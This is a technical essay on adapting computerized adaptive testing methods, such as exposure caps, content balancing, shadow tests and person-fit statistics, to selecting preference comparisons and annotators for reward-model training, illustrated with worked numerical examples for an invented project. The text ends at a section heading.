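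With this change, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts until new ones ran low. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences about Reddit summaries equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which were not in its training data. With about 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the full set. Performance fell when the researchers removed either term, so variety alone does not explain the gain. These results are more relevant to the invented project than most because the labels came from people, but the researchers did not use the resulting reward models to train a language model.

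The selection procedure in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is stricter. It selects exactly one pair of responses for each prompt in a batch, so no prompt in the batch gets more comparisons than another.

### When labels share an error

Five responses form ten pairs, but these provide only four independent feature differences, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. D-optimal selection accounts for this when it adds comparisons one at a time. But it also assumes that the errors in different labels are independent, and comparisons that share a prompt or a response can violate this assumption.

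If a user asks for a one-line answer, annotators will prefer the shorter response in nearly all ten pairs, so the ten labels provide little more evidence than one about whether people like short responses in general. Similarly, if an anchor contains a factual error that annotators notice but the features don't represent, it will lose most of its comparisons, and training will attribute the losses to another feature, such as its length or tone.

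Survey statisticians measure this kind of loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels in each cluster, such as a prompt, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.1, a batch of 200 labels is worth:

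| Labels per prompt | Prompts in the batch | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.1 | 182 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.4 | 143 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.9 | 105 |

Even a weak correlation therefore removes almost half the value of the batch when each prompt supplies ten labels. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed, and the true value will vary between datasets. The formula strictly applies only to averages, such as how often annotators prefer the longer response. The batch loses less value for estimating a reward model's weight on a feature if the comparisons in a cluster differ in that feature in opposite directions, because the shared error then partly cancels.

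### The case for anchors

Repetition can also be useful. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, their answers don't show whether A is better than C. Comparing all four with the same response X puts them on one scale, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and X minus the difference between C and X. Tests depend on such links, such as the statements that the developers of TAPAS repeated across questionnaires.

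People or models can also serve as the link. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) use adaptive tests to measure the ability of language models. They divided large benchmarks into subsets of questions and estimated the properties of each subset separately. They could put the results on one scale because the same models had answered all the questions. During the test, they use the randomesque method, picking each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on particular types.

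A reward model needs fewer anchors than a ranking of separate responses, because it scores all responses with the same weights. When separate scores do need linking, spreading the comparisons across pairs is more efficient than comparing every response with a single anchor. Suppose a developer can collect 20 labels for five responses of about equal quality. Judging each of the ten pairs twice gives a standard error of 0.89 for every difference in score. Comparing one anchor with each of the other four responses five times gives the same standard error for differences from the anchor, but 1.26 for differences between the other four.

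A developer may still want a few fixed comparisons in every batch, for example to see whether annotators' standards change over time. These should be ordinary comparisons that annotators understand well. The anchors that D-optimal selection produces are a poor choice because they are often unusual responses.

### A procedure for the invented project

An item appears at most once in each test, so its exposure rate is enough to show how often people see it. But a prompt can appear ten times in one batch and not at all in the next nine, which gives it an exposure rate of only 10%. The developer should therefore count labels as well as batches for each prompt and each response, both in the current batch and in total. Grouping prompts for nearly the same task also helps, since counting only exact matches would miss this repetition.

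von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe how Duolingo monitors its item bank. They track the highest exposure rate, for which about 20% is a common ceiling in high-stakes tests, and the highest rate within any ability group. They also count the items that hardly ever appear. To summarize how evenly the test uses the bank, they take the entropy of the items' shares of use. Raising e to the power of this entropy gives the number of equally used items that would be just as varied. If a bank could supply 40 tests without repeating an item, but its use is only a quarter as varied as it could be, its effective size is ten tests.

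The same calculation works for a batch of comparisons. If 20 prompts have five labels each and another 100 have one each, the batch has 120 distinct prompts, but the effective number is 89. A fall in the effective number from one batch to the next is an early sign that selection is narrowing.

Han's simulation used a cap of 20%, which was four times the average exposure rate, and that ratio is a reasonable starting point. The 20% figure itself would be useless here, since it would allow 40 of the 200 labels in a batch to come from one prompt. The project has 2,000 labels for 2,000 prompts, or one per prompt on average, so the developer could allow four per prompt in total and two in any batch. With a correlation of 0.1, these caps would keep the design effect to at most 1.1 within a batch and 1.3 overall. If annotators also compare responses to different prompts, each response needs a similar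 cap.

The developer can easily enforce these caps by selecting comparisons one at a time and skipping any that would exceed a cap. This doesn't require the random draws and simulations of Sympson-Hetter, because one program chooses the whole batch and has all the counts.

The developer could also use a discount instead of a cap. With a correlation of 0.1, the second label from a prompt adds as much information as 0.82 independent labels, the fifth 0.49 and the tenth 0.26. The developer would multiply each candidate's information by the corresponding figure, and so choose a fifth comparison from the same prompt only if it is about twice as informative as the best one from a new prompt. The discount can also be weighed against cost. Annotators may judge a second pair faster when they have just read the prompt. If that makes the second label more than 18% cheaper, it gives more information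 per dollar than a comparison from a new prompt that is equally informative before the discount.

To check whether a cap is too tight, the developer can repeat the selection without it, using the same estimates, and count how many uncapped comparisons give the same determinant as the 200 capped ones. This requires no new labels. Suppose the capped batch has two labels per prompt and the uncapped batch has five, which makes the uncapped batch worth 143 independent labels. The cap is then worthwhile if the count is at least 158. The developer should keep the cap if the count is 170 and loosen it if the count is 140.

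The developer should repeat this check for each subject, since the overall figure can hide a shortage like the one at the extremes of Han's ability scale. If only ten prompts concern drug doses, a cap of four labels per prompt allows 40 labels in the whole project, after which the selection has to use less relevant comparisons. Writing more prompts about doses is better than raising the cap, because additional labels on the same ten would share the same errors.

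After several batches, the developer can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. The error for each label is the annotator's choice minus the predicted probability, measured in a consistent direction, such as toward the longer response. If errors from the same prompt are no more alike than errors from different prompts, the cap can be looser. The estimate will be rough, because even 500 pairs of labels, with both labels in a pair from the same prompt, would give a margin of error of about 0.09, almost as large as the assumed correlation.

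## Keeping the mix of subjects and annotators on target

Limiting how often each prompt or response can appear stops a few of them from filling a batch, but 200 comparisons from 200 different prompts could still all be about coding. Exam developers prevent this with content balancing, and most of their methods also work for preference data once there is a target mix. Setting the target is harder, because model developers rarely have an agreed plan for what a preference dataset should cover or whose preferences it should contain.

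### How selecting by information changes the mix

Fisher information doesn't depend on an item's subject. Suppose the geometry items in a mathematics test have a discrimination of 1.5 and the algebra items have a discrimination of 1. When difficulty matches the candidate's ability, a geometry item gives 2.25 times as much information as an algebra item, so the computer keeps choosing geometry items until no well-matched ones are left. Georgiadou and colleagues note that this imbalance may appear only at some ability levels and can make a test unfair to certain groups. For example, if most of the hard items are about geometry, strong candidates are tested mostly on geometry and weak candidates mostly on algebra.

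Changing the mix of subjects changes what the score means. Suppose a candidate's level is 1 in algebra and −1 in geometry. A test with equal numbers of equally discriminating items from both subjects would put this candidate at about 0. If 80% of the items were about geometry, the estimate would be about −0.65, and a candidate with the opposite strengths would get about 0.65. The exam would rank the second candidate far above the first, although both are equally good at mathematics as the exam defines it.

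In preference data, the mix drifts toward subjects where the responses differ most in their features. Two programs may differ in many ways, while two answers to a medical question may differ in only one sentence. Suppose selecting by information alone gives the invented project 120 coding, 60 advice and 20 factual comparisons, and no medical ones. Annotators prefer longer responses to requests for advice (a length weight of 0.5) and shorter responses to coding requests (−0.5), but the reward model has only one length weight. If the responses in each pair differ by one unit of length, the 80 advice and 60 coding comparisons in the target mix would give a weight of about 0.07. The drifted batch would give −0.16, so the reward model would score shorter advice higher, although annotators prefer longer advice.

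Real models can learn some differences between subjects, and the damage from a narrow dataset varies. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) fitted two language models directly to each of five public preference datasets, one of which contains only code. The code dataset raised a Llama model's score on a coding benchmark from 58% to 71% but lowered its score on science questions from 55% to 45%. A Qwen model's coding score rose by a similar amount, and its science score did not fall.

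### Balancing one item at a time

The simplest method of content balancing is a test script, which fixes the subject of every position in the test. A test with one item from subject 1 and two each from subjects 2 and 3 might use the script 2, 3, 1, 3, 2. At each position, the computer picks the best item from that position's subject. Han notes that a script works for only one test length and that every item must belong to exactly one category. To balance three subjects and two item types, the developer therefore needs six combined categories. With four or more such attributes to balance, some categories may contain hardly any items.

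Constrained adaptive testing compares each subject's share of the items given so far with its target, and takes the next item from the subject that is furthest behind. If the target is 40% advice, 30% coding, 20% factual and 10% medical, and the first ten items were five advice, three coding, one factual and one medical, the next item must be factual. This works for tests of any length, but everyone gets the subjects in the same order. A modified version allows any subject that hasn't reached its maximum, which makes the order harder to predict and gives the computer more items to choose from.

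The choice between such methods may have little effect on precision. Leung, Chang and Hau (2003), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated both versions and a third method that adds randomness to the order of subjects. They found no systematic difference in measurement efficiency, but the third method overexposed fewer items.

Some exams specify a range for the number of items on each subject instead of an exact number. Penalty functions suit these exams because they make an item less likely to be chosen as its subject approaches or leaves its range. *WPM for CAT Content Balancing* assigns every eligible item a penalty and gives priority to items with a low penalty that violate no constraint.

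The weighted deviation model goes further by allowing violations, with a penalty for each. Stocking and Swanson developed it in *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing* to reproduce the practice of expert test writers, who balance many requirements at once. Their patent, *Method and apparatus for administration of computerized adaptive tests*, describes the constraints as desired properties rather than strict requirements. The computer picks the item that minimizes a weighted sum of all the deviations from the targets, including any shortfall in information. Suppose one item has information of 0.5 but would put geometry one item over its limit, while another has information of 0.3 and breaks no limit. If the penalty for exceeding the limit is 0.1, the computer picks the first item, because the penalty is smaller than the 0.2 difference in information. If the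 penalty is 0.3, it picks the second. The method always produces a test, but the test may miss some targets.

### Shadow tests

Methods that choose one item at a time can use up good options too early. Suppose a two-item test needs one algebra and one geometry item, and also one pure and one applied item:

| Item | Information |
|---|---|
| Algebra, pure | 0.5 |
| Algebra, applied | 0.3 |
| Geometry, pure | 0.4 |
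| Geometry, applied | 0.1 |

A computer that starts with the most informative item gives pure algebra and then has to give applied geometry, for total information of 0.6. The only other valid test, applied algebra and pure geometry, has a total of 0.7, but the computer can't switch to it once someone has answered the first item.

van der Linden and Reese, in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, solved this by having the computer assemble a complete test before every item. Later work calls it a shadow test, because the test taker sees only one new item from it. The computer writes xᵢ = 1 if item i is in the shadow test and xᵢ = 0 if it isn't. In Han's example of a ten-item mathematics test, it solves this integer program:

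maximize Σ Iᵢxᵢ

subject to

- Σ xᵢ = 10 over all items
- Σ xᵢ = 4 over pure items
- Σ xᵢ = 6 over applied items
- Σ xᵢ = 3 over arithmetic items
- Σ xᵢ = 4 over algebra items
- Σ xᵢ = 3 over geometry items

Here Iᵢ is item i's information at the current estimate of θ. The computer gives the most informative item in the solution, puts the other nine back in the bank and updates the estimate. It then solves the program again with the new information values, fixing xᵢ = 1 for the item already given. Every shadow test meets all the constraints, so the finished test does too. In the two-item example, the computer would assemble the test worth 0.7 and give pure geometry first.

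An item can belong to several categories, so the program can also balance attributes other than subject. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* lists item format, gender orientation and word counts as examples. But Han warns that with a bank of several thousand items or a test of hundreds, the computer may not find the best solution within a second. If no test meets all the constraints, it can also be hard to tell which ones conflict.

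### A batch that meets its targets

A reward model's developer can spend hours on selection, because no annotator is waiting at a screen for the next question. For a batch in the invented project, the program is:

maximize Σ Iᵢxᵢ

subject to

- Σ xᵢ = 80 over advice comparisons
- Σ xᵢ = 60 over coding comparisons
- Σ xᵢ = 40 over factual comparisons
- Σ xᵢ = 20 over medical comparisons

A version one-twentieth the size can be solved by hand. The batch has ten comparisons, of which four must concern advice, three coding, two factual questions and one medicine. Each candidate's value is its mutual information in bits:

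| Subject | Candidates | Selected by information alone | Selected with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.46, 0.40, 0.34, 0.30, 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| Coding | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 | 6 | 3 |
| Factual | 0.44, 0.32, 0.26 | 1 | 2 |
| Medical | 0.28, 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Total information | | 4.64 | 4.19 |

Since every comparison belongs to only one subject, the best solution takes the top four comparisons from one subject, the top three from another, the top two from a third and the top one from the last. Meeting the targets replaces three coding comparisons worth 1.35 bits in total with three others worth 0.90, so the batch loses 0.45 bits, or 10%. If each candidate stands for 20 similar ones, the full batch loses 9 of 93 bits, and the developer would need about 20 more labels to make up for it.

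The 10% overstates the loss, because the total counts a bit of information about coding and a bit about medicine as equally useful. The batch selected by information alone has a higher total but includes no medical comparisons.

The developer doesn't need a shadow test here, but one would be useful if the targets applied only to the whole project. The developer could select a provisional set of 2,000 comparisons with the right mix, send the best 200 to annotators, retrain the reward model, and then select the set again with those 200 fixed. Early batches could then contain more coding, and the final dataset would still meet the targets. The drawback is that the developer would choose the later batches with a reward model trained mostly on code.

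### Why a determinant is harder to maximize

The integer program works well with ordinary software because its objective is a sum to which each comparison adds a fixed amount. In D-optimal selection, the amount a comparison adds depends on what else is in the batch.

Suppose the developer already has information of 1 about the accuracy weight and 1 about the length weight, so the determinant is 1 × 1 = 1. Comparisons A and B each add 1 to the information about accuracy, and comparison C adds 0.6 to the information about length. B alone would double the determinant, but after A it raises the determinant only from 2 to 3, a factor of 1.5. Maximizing the sum of the added information would select A and B, which total 2, over A and C, which total 1.6. D-optimal selection maximizes the determinant, so it selects the more varied pair, A and C, which gives 3.2 instead of 3. Maximizing the determinant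 requires accounting for how all the selected comparisons overlap, which an ordinary linear solver can't do.

Changing the objective can keep the problem linear. *Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* builds shadow tests for several traits by maximizing Kullback-Leibler information, which can be summed across items. However, a sum would not reward variety within a batch of 200 comparisons.

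For the invented project, it's better to keep the determinant and select comparisons one at a time, considering only subjects that still have places left. This procedure is the modified constrained method applied to a batch, and it guarantees at least half the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. The developer can then try to improve the batch by exchanging selected comparisons for unselected ones from the same subject. Unlike in an adaptive test, the developer can undo any choice until the batch goes to the annotators.

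### Who sets the target

Preference datasets usually lack a blueprint, the agreed plan of what an exam covers, and their composition depends heavily on where the prompts came from. In four general datasets that Djuhera and colleagues analyzed, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the data, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically accounted for 2% to 6% each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that information seeking and coding together made up more than 70% of the much larger collection it assembled from public sources.

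An obvious target is the mix of requests in actual use, but that mix depends on which accounts and products are counted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three-quarters of consumer conversations are about practical guidance, information or writing, and calls coding a niche activity. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its figures leave out business accounts and the company's coding product, Codex, so they probably understate technical use. The mix also changes over time. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image model in April 2026.

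A developer may also care more about some errors than others. Suppose the reward model learns each subject separately, and its expected squared error in a subject is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. If w is the subject's share of use multiplied by the harm from an error, the total harm is proportional to

Σ w/n

This is smallest when n is proportional to the square root of w. For a batch of 200, the possible targets are:

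| Target | Advice | Coding | Factual | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in use | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Least harm if all errors are equally harmful | 65 | 56 | 46 | 33 |
| Least harm if medical errors are nine times as harmful | 49 | 42 | 35 | 74 |
| Equal coverage | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the mix in use and equal coverage each cause only 6% more harm than the best allocation. If medical errors are nine times as harmful, equal coverage causes 40% less harm than the mix in use. Equal coverage is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who suspects that errors in the rarer subjects are worse but can't say by how much. The real differences are smaller than calculated, because labels in one subject usually help with others. The invented project keeps the mix in use, but a developer who expects people to act on its medical answers should ask for more than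 20 medical comparisons.

Percentages alone are also a poor guide to whether a subject has enough data. In the study by Djuhera and colleagues, mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO dataset and 17% of TuluDPO. Models trained on the two datasets did about equally well in mathematics, and each dataset led to the better score on one of two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the number and quality of the examples may matter more than their share.

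The same applies to languages, where coverage is very uneven. More than 95% of the pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are in English. *mR3* (2025) describes a collection of 140,000 votes in 126 languages from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models. English makes up 52% of the data, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%, which leaves about a quarter for the other 122 languages. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's comparison website, which collects mostly French data. Its target for each language it adds is tens of thousands of prompts and votes, regardless of how much data the other languages have.

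### Adding annotators to the targets

Every label comes from a particular person, so the developer can also balance the mix of annotators. In the integer program, xᵢⱼ = 1 now means that annotator j labels comparison i. Besides the subject targets, the program needs two kinds of constraint:

- Σ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 over annotators, for each comparison
- Σ xᵢⱼ = 5 over comparisons, for each annotator

The second constraint keeps the workload at five labels per batch. With 20,000 comparisons and 40 annotators, the program has 800,000 variables, but the developer can still select comparison-annotator pairs one at a time.

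A batch can have the right mix of subjects and the right mix of annotators overall, but the wrong mix of annotators within a subject. Suppose ten of the 40 annotators are over 60. They provide 50 labels per batch, or 25%, which may be the intended share. But if all 50 are about advice, they provide 63% of the labels on advice and none on coding, facts or medicine. To prevent this, the developer can require 20, 15, 10 and 5 labels from annotators over 60 in the four subjects.

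The number of such combinations grows quickly, as it does in a test script. Four subjects, five languages and four age groups make 80 combinations, so a batch of 200 labels has only 2.5 for each on average. The whole project's 2,000 labels would provide 25 for each, so targets this detailed should apply to the project as a whole. For each batch, the developer can set targets for just the most important combinations.

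### Choosing the most informative annotators

Liu and colleagues' survey for statisticians mentions methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together. The same three researchers developed one of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share the same reward weights but differ in reliability, k, which can vary by subject. The information from one label is

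k²p(1 − p)ΔΦΔΦᵀ

where p = σ(k β·ΔΦ). The method calculates how much each available pair of comparison and annotator would increase the determinant, selects the best pair, and updates the weights after the label arrives.

They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. The values of k²p(1 − p) for two annotators show why:

| Difference in score | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.4 |
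|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.012 |

The reliable annotator is about five times as informative as the less reliable one when the difference is 1, but when it is 6, only the less reliable annotator makes enough errors to show how large the difference is.

Liu and colleagues conclude, for example, that developers should not rely only on lawyers and judges for legal questions, because people from other fields can offer valuable insights. This doesn't follow from the proof, because their model assumes that non-lawyers have the same values as lawyers but make more errors. There may be good reasons to ask non-lawyers, but the model doesn't include any.

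In a simulation with five weights, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, choosing both comparisons and annotators reduced the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix by a factor of about 34,000 compared with random selection. Since the determinant combines five weights, this is equivalent to about eight times as many labels. Most of the gain came from choosing comparisons. However, the algorithm was given every annotator's true reliability.

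The gains on PRISM were smaller. Liu and colleagues divided its annotators into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, and trained each reward model on 5,000 labels. Each model then picked the best of two to four responses, and they averaged the scores that PRISM's participants had given to the chosen responses. With batches of 50, the average on a 100-point scale was 69.7 for the joint method and 68.7 for random selection. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only the comparisons gave 68.4 with both batch sizes, slightly worse than random selection.

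The method also requires estimates of the annotators' reliability, which Liu and colleagues made beforehand from preference data. They set every group's reliability to 1 in one topic. Fixing a single value would have been enough to set the scale, so they in effect assumed that all the groups are equally reliable in that topic. The invented project would need 160 estimates, one for each annotator in each subject, and has an average of only 12.5 labels for each estimate.

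### Whose preferences count

A model with shared weights can underestimate the reliability of annotators who disagree with the majority. In the earlier example, 24 annotators always prefer the concise response to some prompt and 16 always prefer the detailed one. If the weights follow the majority, the choices of the 16 look like errors, and their estimated reliability k on such prompts falls toward zero. Information is proportional to k² when k is small, so the method would soon stop asking them.

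In a milder case, each person in the minority gets half as many prompts of this kind. The majority's share of the labels then rises from 60% to 75%, and the score difference that the reward model learns rises from 0.41 to 1.10. The estimate would become more precise, but it would no longer describe the 40 annotators. Choosing comparisons can also change the weights, as in the example of length, but choosing annotators directly determines whose judgments count.

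Machine learning researchers have also considered this problem outside reward modeling. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) points out that taking the majority label can systematically underrepresent minority annotators. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats selecting annotators as a separate step and describes a strategy that balances their perspectives to reflect the population.

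For the invented project, the developer should first set each group's share of the labels, then use information only to decide which comparisons the group's members get. It should estimate reliability by showing people the same comparison twice, because someone with a consistent minority view will give the same answer both times. The shares should reflect the people the assistant will serve, except where a subject requires expertise. For example, the developer could reasonably restrict questions about drug doses to annotators with medical training, but not questions about how much detail patients want.

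Fixed shares don't settle the disagreement between groups, because the shared weights still follow the majority. The developer could instead train a separate model for each group, as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does for countries in PRISM. The paper checks whether each model ranks the answers to opinion surveys as people in that country do. But a model trained on one group's 500 labels would have standard errors about twice as large as one trained on all 2,000, so the invented project could support at most two or three such models.

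A group's share of the labels also doesn't show how many people provided them. If five people provide 50 labels each and the errors in each person's labels have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the 250 labels carry only about as much information as 42 independent ones. With five labels from each of 50 people, that figure rises to about 179. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. By contrast, *IndoPref* (2025), which presents a dataset of preferences in Indonesian, acknowledges that its annotators come from a fairly narrow demographic range. A developer with such a narrow pool has to recruit people from the missing groups, because choosing differently among the existing annotators can't supply those groups' views.

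## Detecting annotators and comparisons that do not fit the model

The information calculated for a batch is right only if annotators choose roughly as the model assumes. An annotator who clicks at random provides no information, and one with unusual standards pulls the shared weights toward their own. Testing organizations look for such people by checking for misfit, a pattern of answers that would be very unlikely under the model. This check needs comparisons where the model gives one option a high probability, because neither choice is unlikely when the prediction is 50-50.

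### The standardized log-likelihood

Albers, Meijer and Tendeiro (2016), in *Derivation and Applicability of Asymptotic Results for Multiple Subtests Person-Fit Statistics*, describe lz as one of the most popular statistics for finding people who do not fit. Let p be the predicted chance that an annotator picks the first response in a comparison, and let x be 1 if they pick it and 0 if they don't. The log-likelihood of all the annotator's choices is

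l = Σ [x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)]

If the model is right, l has this mean and variance:

E(l) = Σ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Var(l) = Σ p(1 − p)[ln(p/(1 − p))]²

The statistic is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A large negative lz means that the annotator's choices were less likely than the model predicts. If lz followed a standard normal distribution, about 5% of careful annotators would fall below −1.64.

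Suppose an annotator labels 20 comparisons at random and happens to agree with the model on 10. If the favored response had p = 0.9 every time, l is 10 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1, or −24.1. The mean is −6.5 and the variance 8.7, so lz is about −6.0. The same 10 agreements look very different when the predictions are closer:

| p of the favored response | Expected agreements | lz with 10 agreements |
|---|---|---|
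| 0.9 | 18 | −6.0 |
| 0.8 | 16 | −3.4 |
| 0.7 | 14 | −2.0 |
| 0.6 | 12 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | undefined |

In the last row the variance is zero, because ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Every sequence of 20 choices then has the same probability, so none is unusual. At p = 0.9, we would expect an annotator who clicks at random to reach an lz of −3 after only about five comparisons. At p = 0.6 it takes 216, but each annotator in the invented project labels only 50. Entropy sampling favors comparisons with p near 0.5, which are the worst for finding careless annotators. D-optimal selection makes them easier to find, since the best comparison along a single direction has p near 0.92.

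*Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) gives corrections that address two more problems with lz together. When a test estimates someone's ability from the same answers it is checking, the estimate adapts to those answers, so lz varies too little. With few answers, lz is also skewed, so extreme negative values are more common than the normal distribution implies.

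The first problem is small here because each annotator supplies only 2.5% of the labels, and the developer can remove it by predicting each person's choices with a model trained on everyone else's. The second problem remains, since a careful annotator with 20 comparisons at p = 0.9 has a 0.24% chance of scoring below −3, nearly twice the 0.13% that the normal distribution gives. The developer can avoid this by simulating a few thousand sets of labels from the predicted probabilities and reading the cutoff from the results.

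An annotator's labels may also fit the model in one subject and not in another. Albers and colleagues study tests with several subtests, and one of their methods calculates lz for each subtest and adds the values. With four subtests, the sum should have a standard deviation of 2. Their approximations worked fairly well with only ten items per subtest. With the project's mix of subjects, an annotator's 50 labels include 20 on advice, 15 on coding and 10 on factual questions, but only 5 on medicine.

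### Person fit in adaptive tests

Adaptive tests have the same weakness because they also aim for a 50% chance of success. Rob Meijer and Edith van Krimpen-Stoop review the evidence in a chapter of *Elements of Adaptive Testing*, edited by van der Linden and Glas (2010). In their simulations of adaptive tests, lz did not follow the normal distribution and gave fewer false alarms than intended. A study of other statistics, designed for particular kinds of misfit, allowed false alarms for 10% of normal test takers. For most kinds of misfit, it detected between 1% and 24% of the simulated cases. The lowest of these rates are worse than chance, since flagging 10% of test takers at random would detect about 10% of the cases. Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop attribute the poor detection to short tests and the narrow range of difficulty, since misfit usually shows up as wrong answers to easy items and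 right answers to hard ones.

Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, suggested a simpler check, comparing a person's overall success rate with the 50% that the test aimed for. A candidate who guesses on items with four options gets about 25% right, so the difference soon becomes obvious. The check doesn't work for comparisons, because an annotator who clicks at random on 50-50 comparisons picks each response half the time, as predicted.

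Other signals, such as a response's position on the screen, still work when the model predicts a 50-50 choice. If the developer randomizes which response appears on the left, a careful annotator should pick the left one about half the time. An annotator who picks it 40 times out of 50 is more than four standard errors from that rate, but lz would not detect this.

The strength of an annotator's preferences can also help detect misfit. In *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000) found that with graded answers, the person-fit statistic lz stayed close to its normal distribution even in adaptive tests. They also point out that reducing graded answers to right or wrong is like shortening the test. Developers who train on simple choices should therefore keep the original ratings for checking annotators. On a five-point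 scale, random clicks land on one of the two extreme ratings 40% of the time, while a careful annotator should rarely use them for a near-tie.

Response times can help too. A model that Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop describe splits the logarithm of the time T into separate parts:

ln T = general level + effect of the item + effect of the person + error

Suppose a comparison takes the average annotator 60 seconds and one annotator usually takes 20% longer, so the expected time is 72 seconds. If that annotator answers in 15 seconds and the error in the natural logarithm of time has a standard deviation of 0.4, the answer is 3.9 standard deviations too fast. In a simulation with items from the military's arithmetic test, adding response times detected more misfit than the answers alone did. But speed alone is weak evidence, because a fast annotator might simply know the subject. When researchers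 told job seekers either to answer honestly or to fake their answers, response times identified the right group for just over 64% of them.

### Charts that use the order of the answers

lz ignores when the surprising answers occurred. Someone who gets tired, or stops caring halfway through, may have a reasonable total. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer therefore adapted the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, from industrial quality control. After each answer, the computer calculates a standardized residual:

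T = (x − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Here x is 1 if the annotator agreed with the prediction and p is the predicted chance of agreement. The computer then updates a running total that keeps track of unexpected disagreement:

C = min(0, previous C + T + d)

The allowance d lets the total return toward zero, and the minimum stops an annotator from building up credit through a long run of good answers. A second chart does the same for unexpected agreement. In industry, d is often set to 0.5, which suits detecting a shift of one standard deviation, and the alarm is triggered when the total passes 4 or 5 in either direction.

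Suppose an annotator labels 20 comparisons with p = 0.9 and disagrees with the model on five. lz is −2.2 regardless of the order of the answers. With d = 0.5, each disagreement lowers the total by 2.5 and each agreement raises it by 0.83. If every fourth answer is a disagreement, the three agreements after each one bring the total back to zero, so it never goes below −2.5. The total falls to −12.5 if the five disagreements all come at the end.

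In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001), these charts detected more misfit than other statistics. The usual industrial limits assume normally distributed residuals, which single yes-or-no answers don't produce, so the researchers set limits by simulation. Residuals from groups of ten or more answers were close enough to normal. An annotator in the invented project would need two batches to fill one such group.

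The charts still need informative predictions. If every p is 0.5, someone who starts clicking at random causes no trend at all.

### Ambiguous comparisons

Sometimes the item is at fault. To check for item misfit, a test developer groups people by estimated ability and compares each group's success rate with the rate the item's curve predicts. If strong candidates do no better than weak ones, the item may have two defensible answers or an error in the key. Adaptive selection complicates this check as well. Wang (2013) notes in *The Effect of Nonignorable Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Test on Item Fit* that researchers derived the existing item-fit statistics for fixed tests, where everyone answers every item. In an adaptive test, whether someone sees an item depends on their earlier answers.

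A comparison can also fail to fit the model because it is ambiguous. A user might ask for a "lighter" version of a speech, meaning either shorter or funnier, and receive one response of each kind. Suppose the model gives each annotator a 90% chance of preferring the shorter one, but ten annotators split five to five. The comparison doesn't fit, because the probability that five or fewer would prefer the shorter response is only 0.16%.

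Most comparisons get a single label, however, so the developer has to pool similar ones. Suppose 80 comparisons ask for a text to be edited, and the model gives the favored response a 75% chance of winning each. The favored response should win 60 times, with a standard error of 3.9. If it wins only 48 times, something is wrong with these comparisons as a group, and the quickest way to find out what is to read a dozen of them.

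### Standards that change over time

An item's difficulty can also drift. A question about a tax rule becomes harder when the rule changes, and a leaked question becomes easier. As Zhuang and colleagues note, adaptive testing assumes that the person's proficiency stays constant during the test. That is reasonable for an hour-long test, but a project with weekly batches has to assume that its annotators' proficiency stays constant for ten weeks.

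Suppose the developer tells annotators after batch 5 to stop rewarding unnecessary length. For each batch, the developer calculates how much less or more often annotators chose the longer response than predicted, in standard errors, and updates a CUSUM with d = 0.5:

| Batch | Difference from prediction | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| 7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 8 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
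| 9 | −1.4 | −4.1 |

No single batch would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the total passes −4 in batch 9. The predictions must come from a model trained only on the early batches, because each round of retraining on newer labels fits the model to part of the change. The differences would then shrink even though the old and new labels still contradict each other.

When guidelines change at a known time, researchers can simply compare the labels from before and after. When the time of a change is unknown, they can test for a change point, the moment when a person's performance shifts abruptly. *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing* proposes three statistics for this test.

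### Groups that read the same comparison differently

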